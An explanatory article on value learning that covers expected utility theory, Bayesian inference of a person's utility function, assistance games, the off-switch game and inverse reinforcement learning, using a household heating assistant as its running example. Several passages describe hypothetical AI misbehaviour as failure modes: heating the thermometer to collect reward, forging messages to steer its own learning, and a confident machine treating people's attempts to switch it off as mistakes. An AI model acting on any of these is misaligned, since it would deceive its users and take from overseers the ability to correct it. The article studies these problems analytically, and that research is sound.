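# Learning Utilities That Cannot Be Observed, and Comparing Them Across Agents

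## Utility functions and why they are not observed

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number, which is the average over the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what a person wants. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to specify what a machine should pursue, most simply by writing the function down and building it in. But nobody knows how to write down most of what people care about, so some researchers study agents that must infer a utility function from experience and act on their best guess in the meantime. Daniel Dewey called such an agent a "value learner".

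Suppose a household assistant controls the heating, and every extra degree raises the bill. The resident has never worked out how many pounds a degree is worth to her, let alone told the assistant, so it has to infer this from what she does. If two people share the house, the assistant also has to weigh one person's warmth against the other's money, and their utility functions have no common scale for that comparison.

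### Preferences over lotteries

The theory derives utilities from preferences. Suppose the resident compares a cold house, a lukewarm house and a warm house, with the same bill in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions on such preferences. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she finds lukewarm at least as good as cold, and warm at least as good as lukewarm, then she finds warm at least as good as cold. If the number of outcomes is finite, these conditions guarantee that some assignment of numbers, called an ordinal utility function, matches her ranking. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 1000 describe her preferences equally well.

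A ranking is enough for someone who knows what each choice will bring. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* ties ordinal utility to those circumstances, which it calls unusual. Heating a house is a more usual case, because the boiler may fail or the night may turn out colder than forecast. The assistant is therefore choosing between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Ordinal numbers are not enough for that choice, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four outcomes keep the same order, but the second lottery now averages 5 and has the higher average.

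In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which further conditions yield numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. Preferences must be complete and transitive over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Continuity requires that if the resident ranks cold below lukewarm and lukewarm below warm, some lottery between cold and warm is exactly as good to her as lukewarm for certain. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A to B when each comes with the same chance of some third thing happening instead. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, lists one more condition that he says people often forget, which is that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter to her, however many coin tosses or draws produce them.

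The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

where the lottery L gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂, and so on. The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. A utility function of this kind is cardinal. Besides the order of the outcomes, it conveys how large one gap is compared with another.

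Each of the conditions has critics. Stefánsson reports that Robert Aumann doubted completeness in 1962 because he saw no reason why rationality should require people to rank lotteries they will never face. Continuity implies that you would accept some small enough risk of death for the chance of £10. Many people say they would not, even though they would cross a road to pick up a dropped £10 note.

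The best-known problem with independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people offered £2,400 for certain prefer it to a lottery with a 33% chance of £2,500, a 66% chance of £2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that 0.34·u(2400) is greater than 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second would mean the reverse, so no function u fits both. One response is to redescribe the outcomes, since getting nothing after turning down a certain £2,400 is disappointing and therefore worse than merely getting nothing. Some philosophers think instead that the preferences are reasonable and the theory is too strict. Stefánsson judges that economists mostly keep expected utility as a standard for rational choice even where they give it up as a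 description of people. Inferring a utility function from behaviour depends on that description being accurate, and a person with Allais's preferences has no such function over amounts of money.

### Putting a number on a lukewarm house

The theorem also suggests a way to measure utility, which Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926. We assign the cold house a utility of 0 and the warm house a utility of 1. We then offer the resident a choice between a lukewarm house for certain and a lottery that gives her a warm house with probability p and a cold one otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the lottery has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the lukewarm house also has a utility of 0.7. If she were instead indifferent at p = 0.1, the lukewarm house would have a utility of 0.1, making it barely better to her than the cold one.

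The same procedure can measure how the bill affects her utility. If she is also indifferent between a lukewarm house and a warm house that costs £40 more, then the warm house at the higher cost also has a utility of 0.7, and paying the extra £40 lowers her utility by 0.3.

The choice of 0 for cold and 1 for warm was arbitrary. With 10 for cold and 30 for warm, the same indifference gives lukewarm a utility of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 20, with 10 added, and they represent the same preferences and lead to the same decisions. For example, an old boiler that gives a warm house four times in five and a cold one otherwise has an expected utility of 0.8 on the first scale and 26 on the second, which is higher than lukewarm on both. In general, the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so this change never reorders the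 options as long as a is positive.

So neither the zero nor the unit of the utility scale is a fact about the resident. Utilities of 30 for a warm house and 10 for a cold one don't mean that she finds the warm house three times as good, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. Ratios between differences in utility do stay the same under every change of scale, so going from cold to lukewarm always gives her 70% of the gain in utility she would get from going from cold to warm.

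### What kind of thing utility is

Economists once took people to be seeking pleasure, and used "utility" to mean the quantity of pleasure a thing gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, traces the move away from this meaning to criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back cardinal numbers, but they derived them from choices between lotteries and made no claim about pleasure. In the newer sense of the word, a resident who keeps the house cold because she worries about the climate may assign high utility to evenings she does not enjoy.

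The 0.7 may not even measure how strongly she prefers one thing to another. A neighbour who feels just as she does about the three temperatures but detests gambling might demand a 90% chance of warmth before giving up his lukewarm house, and the procedure would then put lukewarm at 0.9 for him. Critics object that the theory mixes up attitudes to outcomes with attitudes to risk itself. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Stefánsson quotes, replies that the theory applies only to people who neither like nor dislike the act of gambling, because it assumes that they care only about the final probabilities. This reply answers the objection, but it means that the theory does not apply to the neighbour.

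Economists have often replied that utility is only a mathematical summary of choices, so it does not matter what goes on in a person's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can take preferences as basic and derive utility from them, or take utility as basic and use it to determine what the agent should prefer. If utility only summarises what you were going to do anyway, advising you that an option has the highest expected utility gives you no reason to choose it. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regard a preference as a judgement distinct from the choice it explains. A heating assistant needs something like this view. If the resident leaves the radiator on overnight by mistake, her choice is poor evidence of what she wants, but on the pure summary view no choice could count as a mistake.

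### Three reasons why utility stays out of sight

The most obvious reason is that other people can observe only what a person chooses and says. The 0.7 had to be inferred from an indifference between options set up for that purpose, and such options rarely arise in ordinary life. The assistant can observe the resident turning up the thermostat in January, but not what she expected the bill to be or whether she had noticed the open window.

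Even if she gave the assistant her complete utility function, it might still be unable to observe the outcomes to which the function assigns numbers. With only a thermometer in the hall, the assistant cannot tell whether the bedroom is warm or whether a pipe behind the kitchen wall has frozen, so it would know the utility of each state of the house but not which state it had brought about.

Giving the agent a reward, a number meant to measure how well it is doing, does not solve these two problems, because the reward can be high when the utility is low. Suppose the reward rises as the reading on the hall thermometer gets closer to 21 degrees. The agent could get full reward in a freezing house by pointing a fan heater at the thermometer. If the designer forgot to include the electricity tariff in the reward, the agent could also run up the bill without losing any reward. A value learner treats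 reward as evidence about utility and weighs it like other evidence.

### Histories, policies and beliefs

At each step, an agent performs an action a and then receives an observation o from its environment. The sequence so far, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), is the interaction history. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy as a function from the history so far to the next action. A policy covers every history that might occur, so "turn the heating up whenever the reading falls below 18" is a policy, while "turn the heating up now" is only an action. Some authors also let a policy choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the history.

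The agent does not know what sort of environment it is in. It therefore considers a range of possible environments, each of which assigns a probability to the next observation given the history and the latest action. Before it has seen anything, it gives each environment ν a weight w(ν), and these weights are its prior. Experience then changes them by Bayes' rule. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) writes the rule out for an agent that receives rewards as well as observations; with observations alone it reads

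w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · ν(o₁ | a₁) · ν(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) · … · ν(oₜ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ).

Each environment's new weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to each observation the agent received, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to".) The agent's actions contribute no factors, because the agent chooses them by the same policy whichever environment it is in.

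Suppose the assistant thinks the house is equally likely to be well insulated or draughty. An hour of heating brings the hall to 20 degrees with probability 0.8 in a well insulated house and 0.2 in a draughty one. The assistant heats for an hour and the hall reaches 20. The weights are now 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for well insulated and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for draughty, which rescale to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A second success would raise the probability of good insulation to about 0.94, while a failure would return it to 0.5.

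AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has a prior over every environment that a computer program could produce. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains that a program q that is |q| bits long gets the weight 2 to the power −|q|, so each additional bit halves the weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as planning with its current beliefs about the environment and revising them as observations come in. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a convenient limiting case, and much of the mathematics of value learning uses its framework.

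AIXI maximises reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* works with a more general agent, whose utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each interaction history. Such an agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

Σ w(ν | h) · E[u | π, ν, h],

where the sum runs over all the environments ν and E[u | π, ν, h] is the utility to expect from following π in environment ν, starting from the history h. Adding up rewards is then just one possible utility function, one that looks at nothing except the signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops rewards altogether and lets the environment produce only observations.

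This freedom allows utility functions for which no policy is best. Suppose servicing the boiler is worth slightly more for each day the household puts it off, but worth nothing if it never happens. A policy can then always do better by waiting one more day before servicing it. *Value Under Ignorance* rules out such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which roughly means that events very late in a history can change its utility only very slightly.

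A utility function over histories also cannot distinguish between states of the world that produce the same history. If the frozen pipe leaves no trace in any observation, the histories with and without it are identical and get the same utility. At best, that utility is an average over the states of the house that are consistent with the history.

Everything so far assumes that somebody has supplied u. Without that assumption, the agent could treat u as one more unknown, with a prior over candidate utility functions that it updates by Bayes' rule. This requires each hypothesis to assign probabilities to observations. "The house is draughty" does so, but "lukewarm is worth 0.7" assigns none to thermometer readings, or even to which button the resident will press, until someone adds an assumption about how her utility relates to what the agent can observe. This raises the questions of how an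 agent can infer a utility function and what justifies the assumption it uses.

Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to two utility functions for the same resident. Turning up the heating tonight gains 0.3 under the first and loses 0.2 under the second. The average is a gain of 0.05, so the assistant turns it up. Now double every number in the second function. It still describes the same preferences, but the loss is now 0.4 and the average is a loss of 0.05, so the assistant leaves the heating alone. The same problem arises with two residents who have one utility function each. What justifies comparing two utility functions when the zero and unit of each are arbitrary?

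## An agent that learns its own utility function

An agent that is unsure of its own utility function has to judge a possible future by how likely it is and how good it would be under each utility function that might be the right one. Dewey (2011) expressed this as a formula in *Learning What to Value*. He argued that machines far more intelligent than people would often work against us if they only maximised reward. His value learner differs from a reward-maximising agent in two ways.

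### From rewards to candidate utility functions

Let h₀ be the history so far, and let h be a complete history, one that begins with h₀ and continues to the end of the agent's life. A reward maximiser picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P₁(h | h₀, a) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ),

where the sum runs over all complete histories and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards in h. P₁ is the probability, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible, that events will follow h if it does a now and chooses by the same rule afterwards.

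The first change replaces the rewards with a utility function of the whole history:

Σ P₁(h | h₀, a) · U(h).

Designers can now give a low value to heating only the thermometer, but they still have to write out U in full before they switch the agent on.

The second change gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions in place of a single one:

Σ P₁(h | h₀, a) · Σ P₂(U | h) · U(h).

The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions. U(h) is how good the history h would be if U were the right function, and P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in h. (Adding these terms assumes that the candidates share a scale, which needs its own justification.) P₂ depends on all of h, not just h₀, so the agent judges each possible future by what it would know about its goal at the end of that future. This is why it can be worth the agent's time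 to learn more about its goal.

P₂, the value-learning map, assigns probabilities to the candidate utility functions given an interaction history, and the designers have to supply it. Dewey's agent can learn any utility function in its pool, but only if we give it "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". If P₁ is wrong, the agent's forecasts fail and Bayes' rule shifts weight to better environments, but errors in P₂ are not corrected this way. An assistant whose map treats shivering as a sign of contentment will grow more confident with every shiver, and no thermometer reading will correct it. A more capable machine would draw better inferences from its map, but if the map is bad it would only reach the wrong answer sooner. LessWrong's description of value learning as a technique that improves as machines become more capable is therefore true only of the inference.

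For a given map, the inner sum depends only on h, so we could call it V(h) and say that the value learner maximises the fixed utility function V. That makes the value learner mathematically a special case of the previous agent. But instead of specifying how many pounds a degree of warmth is worth, its designers have to specify how strongly a press of the "warmer" button supports one price over another, which may be easier.

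### What a question is worth

Suppose the heating assistant has two candidate utility functions, each with probability 0.5. The first assigns 1 to an evening with the heating on and 0 to an evening with it off. The second does the reverse. If the assistant acts immediately, either action has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The assistant could ask the resident first. Her answer is right 90% of the time, and the interruption lowers utility by 0.1 under both candidates. If she says she wants the heating on, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.9. The assistant then turns the heating on, with an expected utility of 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.8. If she says she wants it off, the same calculation with the candidates swapped also gives 0.8. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for acting at once, and it would remain the better choice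 as long as the interruption lowered utility by less than 0.4.

If the first candidate instead starts with a probability of 0.95, acting at once is worth 0.95. If the assistant asks and hears "off", the first candidate still has a probability of about 0.68, so the assistant turns the heating on anyway. Since no answer can change what it does, asking would only lower the expected utility by 0.1, and the assistant has no reason to ask even though it is still unsure what she wants.

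Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that makes this calculation. It generates possible answers to a question, estimates how well it could act after each one, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting now. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. Another research group's assistant, trained to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

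The method also took account of mistakes that users can easily correct. In a question-answering test where users could correct wrong answers, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including the corrections. A heating assistant could reason the same way about turning up a radiator, which is easy to undo, but not about buying a new boiler. Language models simulated all the users in these tests, and trials with real users are the proposed next step.

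In this system, a language model also fills the role of P₂. It generates a few guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. There is no written rule for what counts as evidence, so whether the map is sound depends on whether the model interprets people correctly.

### Evidence about the goal and the goal itself

The resident's answer is valuable to the assistant only because it helps the assistant choose, since hearing it has no utility in itself under either candidate. Suppose the assistant could send itself a message in her name saying that she wants the heating on. A sensible map gives this message the same probability under both candidates, so the probability of each candidate stays at 0.5. If forging the message reduces utility by 0.1, the plan has an expected utility of 0.4, which is less than that of acting at once. An agent rewarded for each such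 message would instead forge as many as it could.

This depends on the map. A map that treated every message as genuine would rate the forged answer as highly as a real one. Dewey claimed that a value learner cannot steer its own learning, but later authors have disputed this.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that someone writes a description of some values on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values the paper describes. The machine does not know what those values are, but it can form hypotheses and gather evidence about them. Its goal stays the same while its beliefs about the values change. The machine would gain nothing by writing a new paper with values that are easier to realise, because its goal refers to the original paper.

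The mathematics of learning one's own utility is older than either proposal. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot worked on what they called adaptive utility. In their model, a person's utility function has an unknown parameter, and she updates her beliefs about it by Bayes' rule as she experiences different outcomes. For example, a resident who has never spent a winter at 17 degrees may not know how much she would mind it. She could find out by spending a week at 17, so the experiment has some value even if the week is unpleasant. A heating assistant differs because someone else in the house already knows at least part of the answer and can help it learn.

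### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made that second person part of the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that she acts optimally and on her own. The paper identified two flaws in using this method directly. A machine that watches someone make coffee and adopts her goal will try to get coffee for itself, and a person who knows that a machine is learning from her has reason to act differently than she would alone.

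The alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a machine. The game starts with a random draw of an initial state of the world and a parameter θ that fixes the person's preferences. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. At each step both players see the state and choose actions, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. Both try to maximise the same total of R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ). The paper calls R a reward function, but the machine's policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen, not on observed rewards. R is therefore a utility function that the machine has to infer from the person's actions.

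Because the two players share a goal, the person gains whenever the machine understands her better. The paper shows this with an example in which the person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that assumes she is doing the best she can by herself will infer from two staples that she favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the machine infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of both, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the machine's. In the best joint strategy, she makes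 one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

If a machine assumes that people act as if nobody is watching, they have a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the rewards more accurately when demonstrations were chosen to be informative than when they were chosen to score well. They also warn that the best joint strategy assumes the two players have coordinated in advance, which is a problem because the person can't be programmed to follow it.

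The game has one person in it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that with several people, impossibility results from voting theory apply, and each person may have a reason to mislead the machine about what she wants.

### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their machine is considering an action that would give a person a utility of U, which may be positive or negative. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the machine off.

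Take the assistant that gives equal probability to a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.2 from turning up the heating tonight. Going ahead is worth 0.05 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the action and the resident knows what she wants, she will let it proceed when there is a gain and stop it when there is a loss. Proposing is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, so the assistant does better by 0.10 if it leaves her the switch. In general, for a person who always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring to her is

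Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the machine's gain from deferring instead of switching itself off, and the second is its gain from deferring instead of going ahead. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss. The machine defers because her decision contains information. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

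People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Suppose the resident wrongly refuses one good proposal in twenty but never approves a bad one. If a gain and a loss are equally likely, deferring is still worth 0.1425, against 0.05 for going ahead. But if the assistant is 99% sure of the gain, going ahead is worth 0.295 and deferring about 0.282, so the assistant does better by not deferring to her.

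### When the machine has learned all it expects to learn

This leads to an objection that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. As it learns more, it has less left to find out, and eventually the harm from her small errors outweighs the benefit of her information. *The Off-Switch Game* supports this reasoning mathematically, showing that Δ falls to zero as the machine's uncertainty disappears, and that a machine certain of U finds deferring optimal only if the person never makes a mistake.

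The machine can reach this point without being certain. When the assistant deciding whether to ask a question gave the first candidate a probability of 0.95, it was still unsure of its goal, but no answer would have changed what it did. It could also expect to learn more by watching the resident than by obeying her.

Even a machine that knows her utility function perfectly may need correcting, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't, such as that a guest is arriving tonight. This weakens a defender's reply that a machine which has correctly learned what she wants no longer needs correcting. A more serious problem is that the machine may have learned the wrong utility function. If the right one was never in its pool, or if P₂ leads it to misread her behaviour, the machine can still become confident, and it will then treat her attempts to switch it off as mistakes. We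 want an off switch mostly for cases like this, where the argument for deference fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines need an "appropriate level" of uncertainty, but the argument does not guarantee that the uncertainty will last as long as we need it.

Misplaced confidence can do harm well before it becomes certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives probability b, and she places her block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would have had to do this, while someone who wanted the second was equally likely to start at the side or on top, so the robot raises b to 2b/(1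 + b). If b was 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, so the robot still thinks the second shape is more likely and puts its block on top. Had she put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the second shape. If b starts below one third, she gets the wrong shape wherever she places her block.

The proposed remedy is a robot that assumes the person is choosing her block partly to inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as evidence that she wants the first. In the limit of a fully rational person, the robot becomes certain after this single move, whatever the value of b. The proof covers games in which the person can signal her goal without giving up anything, and it assumes the robot is right about how she reasons, so a careless person's block could mislead it.

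### Assistance games on a larger scale

Solving an assistance game exactly is hard even when the game is small. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, a single round has about 30 billion possible pairs of policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version that the players repeat many times, with preferences that may change from round to round. They give efficient learning rules that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. Their assistant sees the reward after each round, unlike the heating assistant.

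Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up guarantees and trained a neural network. Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only her actions. An 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten types of block, counting air, allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

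PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before it acts, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

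The researchers then compared it with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of language model training. One had learned to predict a builder's next actions, and the other had gone on to imitate a human expert helping someone. Each assistant worked with a simulated builder on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
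|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed that when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The comparison does not include an assistant with the full training from human feedback that most chatbots receive, because the researchers found no easy way to apply that training to the game.

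The assistant learned its value-learning map from examples with known answers. In each training game, the researchers picked a house from a collection and trained the network to predict it from the players' actions. A heating assistant could not be trained the same way, because nobody has a collection of residents' utility functions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language models could train on written descriptions of tasks, with a second model judging whether the assistant had completed each task.

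Some researchers prefer not to infer goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that fills in text only while the text is predictable and leaves the hard-to-predict decisions to the person. A similar heating assistant might handle the routine settings and let the resident choose the settings on an unusual evening. It would not need to know why she wanted a particular setting, but it would still have to predict what she does.

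AssistanceZero also needed such predictions, which came from a simulated person it practised with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight of these simulated people. Two built the house as efficiently as they could and finished at least 99% of it within ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players, but they predicted real players' next actions poorly. Three others imitated recordings of five people and predicted them well, but finished at most 41% in that time. The remaining three combined imitation with planning, and the best of them finished 75%. Assistants that had practised with one of these last three were generally the most helpful across the different simulated players, while those that had practised with the two efficient builders were the least helpful.

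## What choices reveal about a utility function

A utility function alone does not predict what the resident will do. A value-learning map that learns from her behaviour therefore also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's utility function produces the choices we observe.

### The exponential rule

The usual choice model makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of b times its utility:

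P(x) = exp(b·u(x)) / Σ exp(b·u(y)),

where the sum runs over all the options y that were open to her. The number b measures how reliably she picks the better option. If b is 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. Machine learning researchers call a person who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses, each with probability 0.5. Under the "warmth" hypothesis, turning the heating up tonight is worth 2 more to the resident than leaving it off. Under the "thrift" hypothesis, it is worth 2 less. With b = 1, she turns it up with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 if warmth is right and 0.12 if thrift is right. If she turns it up, the probability of warmth rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second such choice raises it to 0.98. If the assistant had assumed b = 0.1, the first choice would have raised the probability of warmth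 only to 0.55.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the person always picks the best option, but that some of her reasons are hidden from the observer. If the hidden part of each option's utility varies at random according to what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, her choices follow the exponential rule exactly. So if the resident leaves the heating off one cold evening in eight, she may be making a mistake or she may have a good reason each time, such as a fever, and the frequencies are the same either way. An assistant that assumes mistakes would try to correct her, while one that assumes hidden reasons would leave the thermostat alone.

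According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have no preference between them, because neither city is better and the two are not equally good. Neither reading of the choice allows for this, and the exponential rule would still count it as evidence that Lisbon has the higher utility.

### Caring more and choosing more consistently

The formula contains b and u only as a product. If we double every utility and halve b, no choice probability changes. A gap of 2 with b = 1 and a gap of 4 with b = 0.5 both mean that the resident turns the heating up 88% of the time, and we could not learn which is right by watching her. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem for people playing games against each other, where a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless player with a lot at stake.

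For a single resident this often does no harm, because multiplying her utility function by a positive number leaves her preferences unchanged. It matters as soon as a second resident moves in. Suppose she chooses warmth over saving money 88% of the time, and he chooses saving money over warmth 73% of the time. If the assistant assumes b = 1 for both, it infers a gap of 2 for her and 1 for him, so adding the two favours turning the heating up. But if he is merely less consistent, with b = 0.25, his gap is 4 and the sum favours leaving it off. (Some authors have proposed treating consistency as a measure of how much people care, which would need its own defence.)

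The problem can also arise within one person. The resident may compare electricity tariffs carefully at her desk and adjust the thermostat half asleep. If the assistant uses the same b for both, it will underestimate how much she cares about warmth, because her night-time choices are erratic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat b as one fixed number. It proposes varying b so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less, although someone still has to decide which choices those are.

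Mistakes can reveal how strongly a resident prefers one option to another. If she never errs, and always picks warm over lukewarm and lukewarm over cold, we learn only the order of the three. If she picks lukewarm over cold 88% of the time and warm over lukewarm 73% of the time, the exponential rule with b = 1 gives utility gaps of 2 and 1. Going from cold to lukewarm therefore matters twice as much to her as going from lukewarm to warm, and we learn this without offering her any lotteries. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result, but they warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. With a different rule for how often she errs, the same percentages would give different gaps.

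### What remains open when people choose ideally

Heating a house involves a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Inverse reinforcement learning models this with a set of states (such as a cold house or a warm one), the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The person's utility for a history is the sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

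where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. As in an assistance game, the "reward function" R describes utility, here what each step contributes to the total. Researchers then apply the exponential rule to the total that she can expect from each action if she acts optimally afterwards.

The method can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

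But even perfect data from a perfect chooser would not determine R uniquely, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 in the paper that formally introduced the problem. If a person always acts optimally, we see which action is best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. In the extreme case, an R that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

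The exponential rule narrows this down, because the frequency of each action shows how far that action falls short of the best one. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what remains undetermined when we know b, γ and the transition probabilities. Two kinds of change to R leave every choice probability unchanged.

One is potential shaping. We give each state s any number Φ(s) we like, and replace R by

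R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 0.9, and Φ = 10 for a warm house and 0 for a cold one, the resident gets an extra 9 in an hour when the house goes from cold to warm, loses 1 when it stays warm, and loses 10 when it goes from warm to cold. If she warms a cold house and then lets it cool, the discounted changes total 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she warms it and keeps it warm forever, they total 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. They also total 0 for every other plan that starts from a cold house, so she has no reason to behave differently. A person who loves the moment when the house warms up and dislikes every warm hour after that can therefore act exactly like one who has neither feeling.

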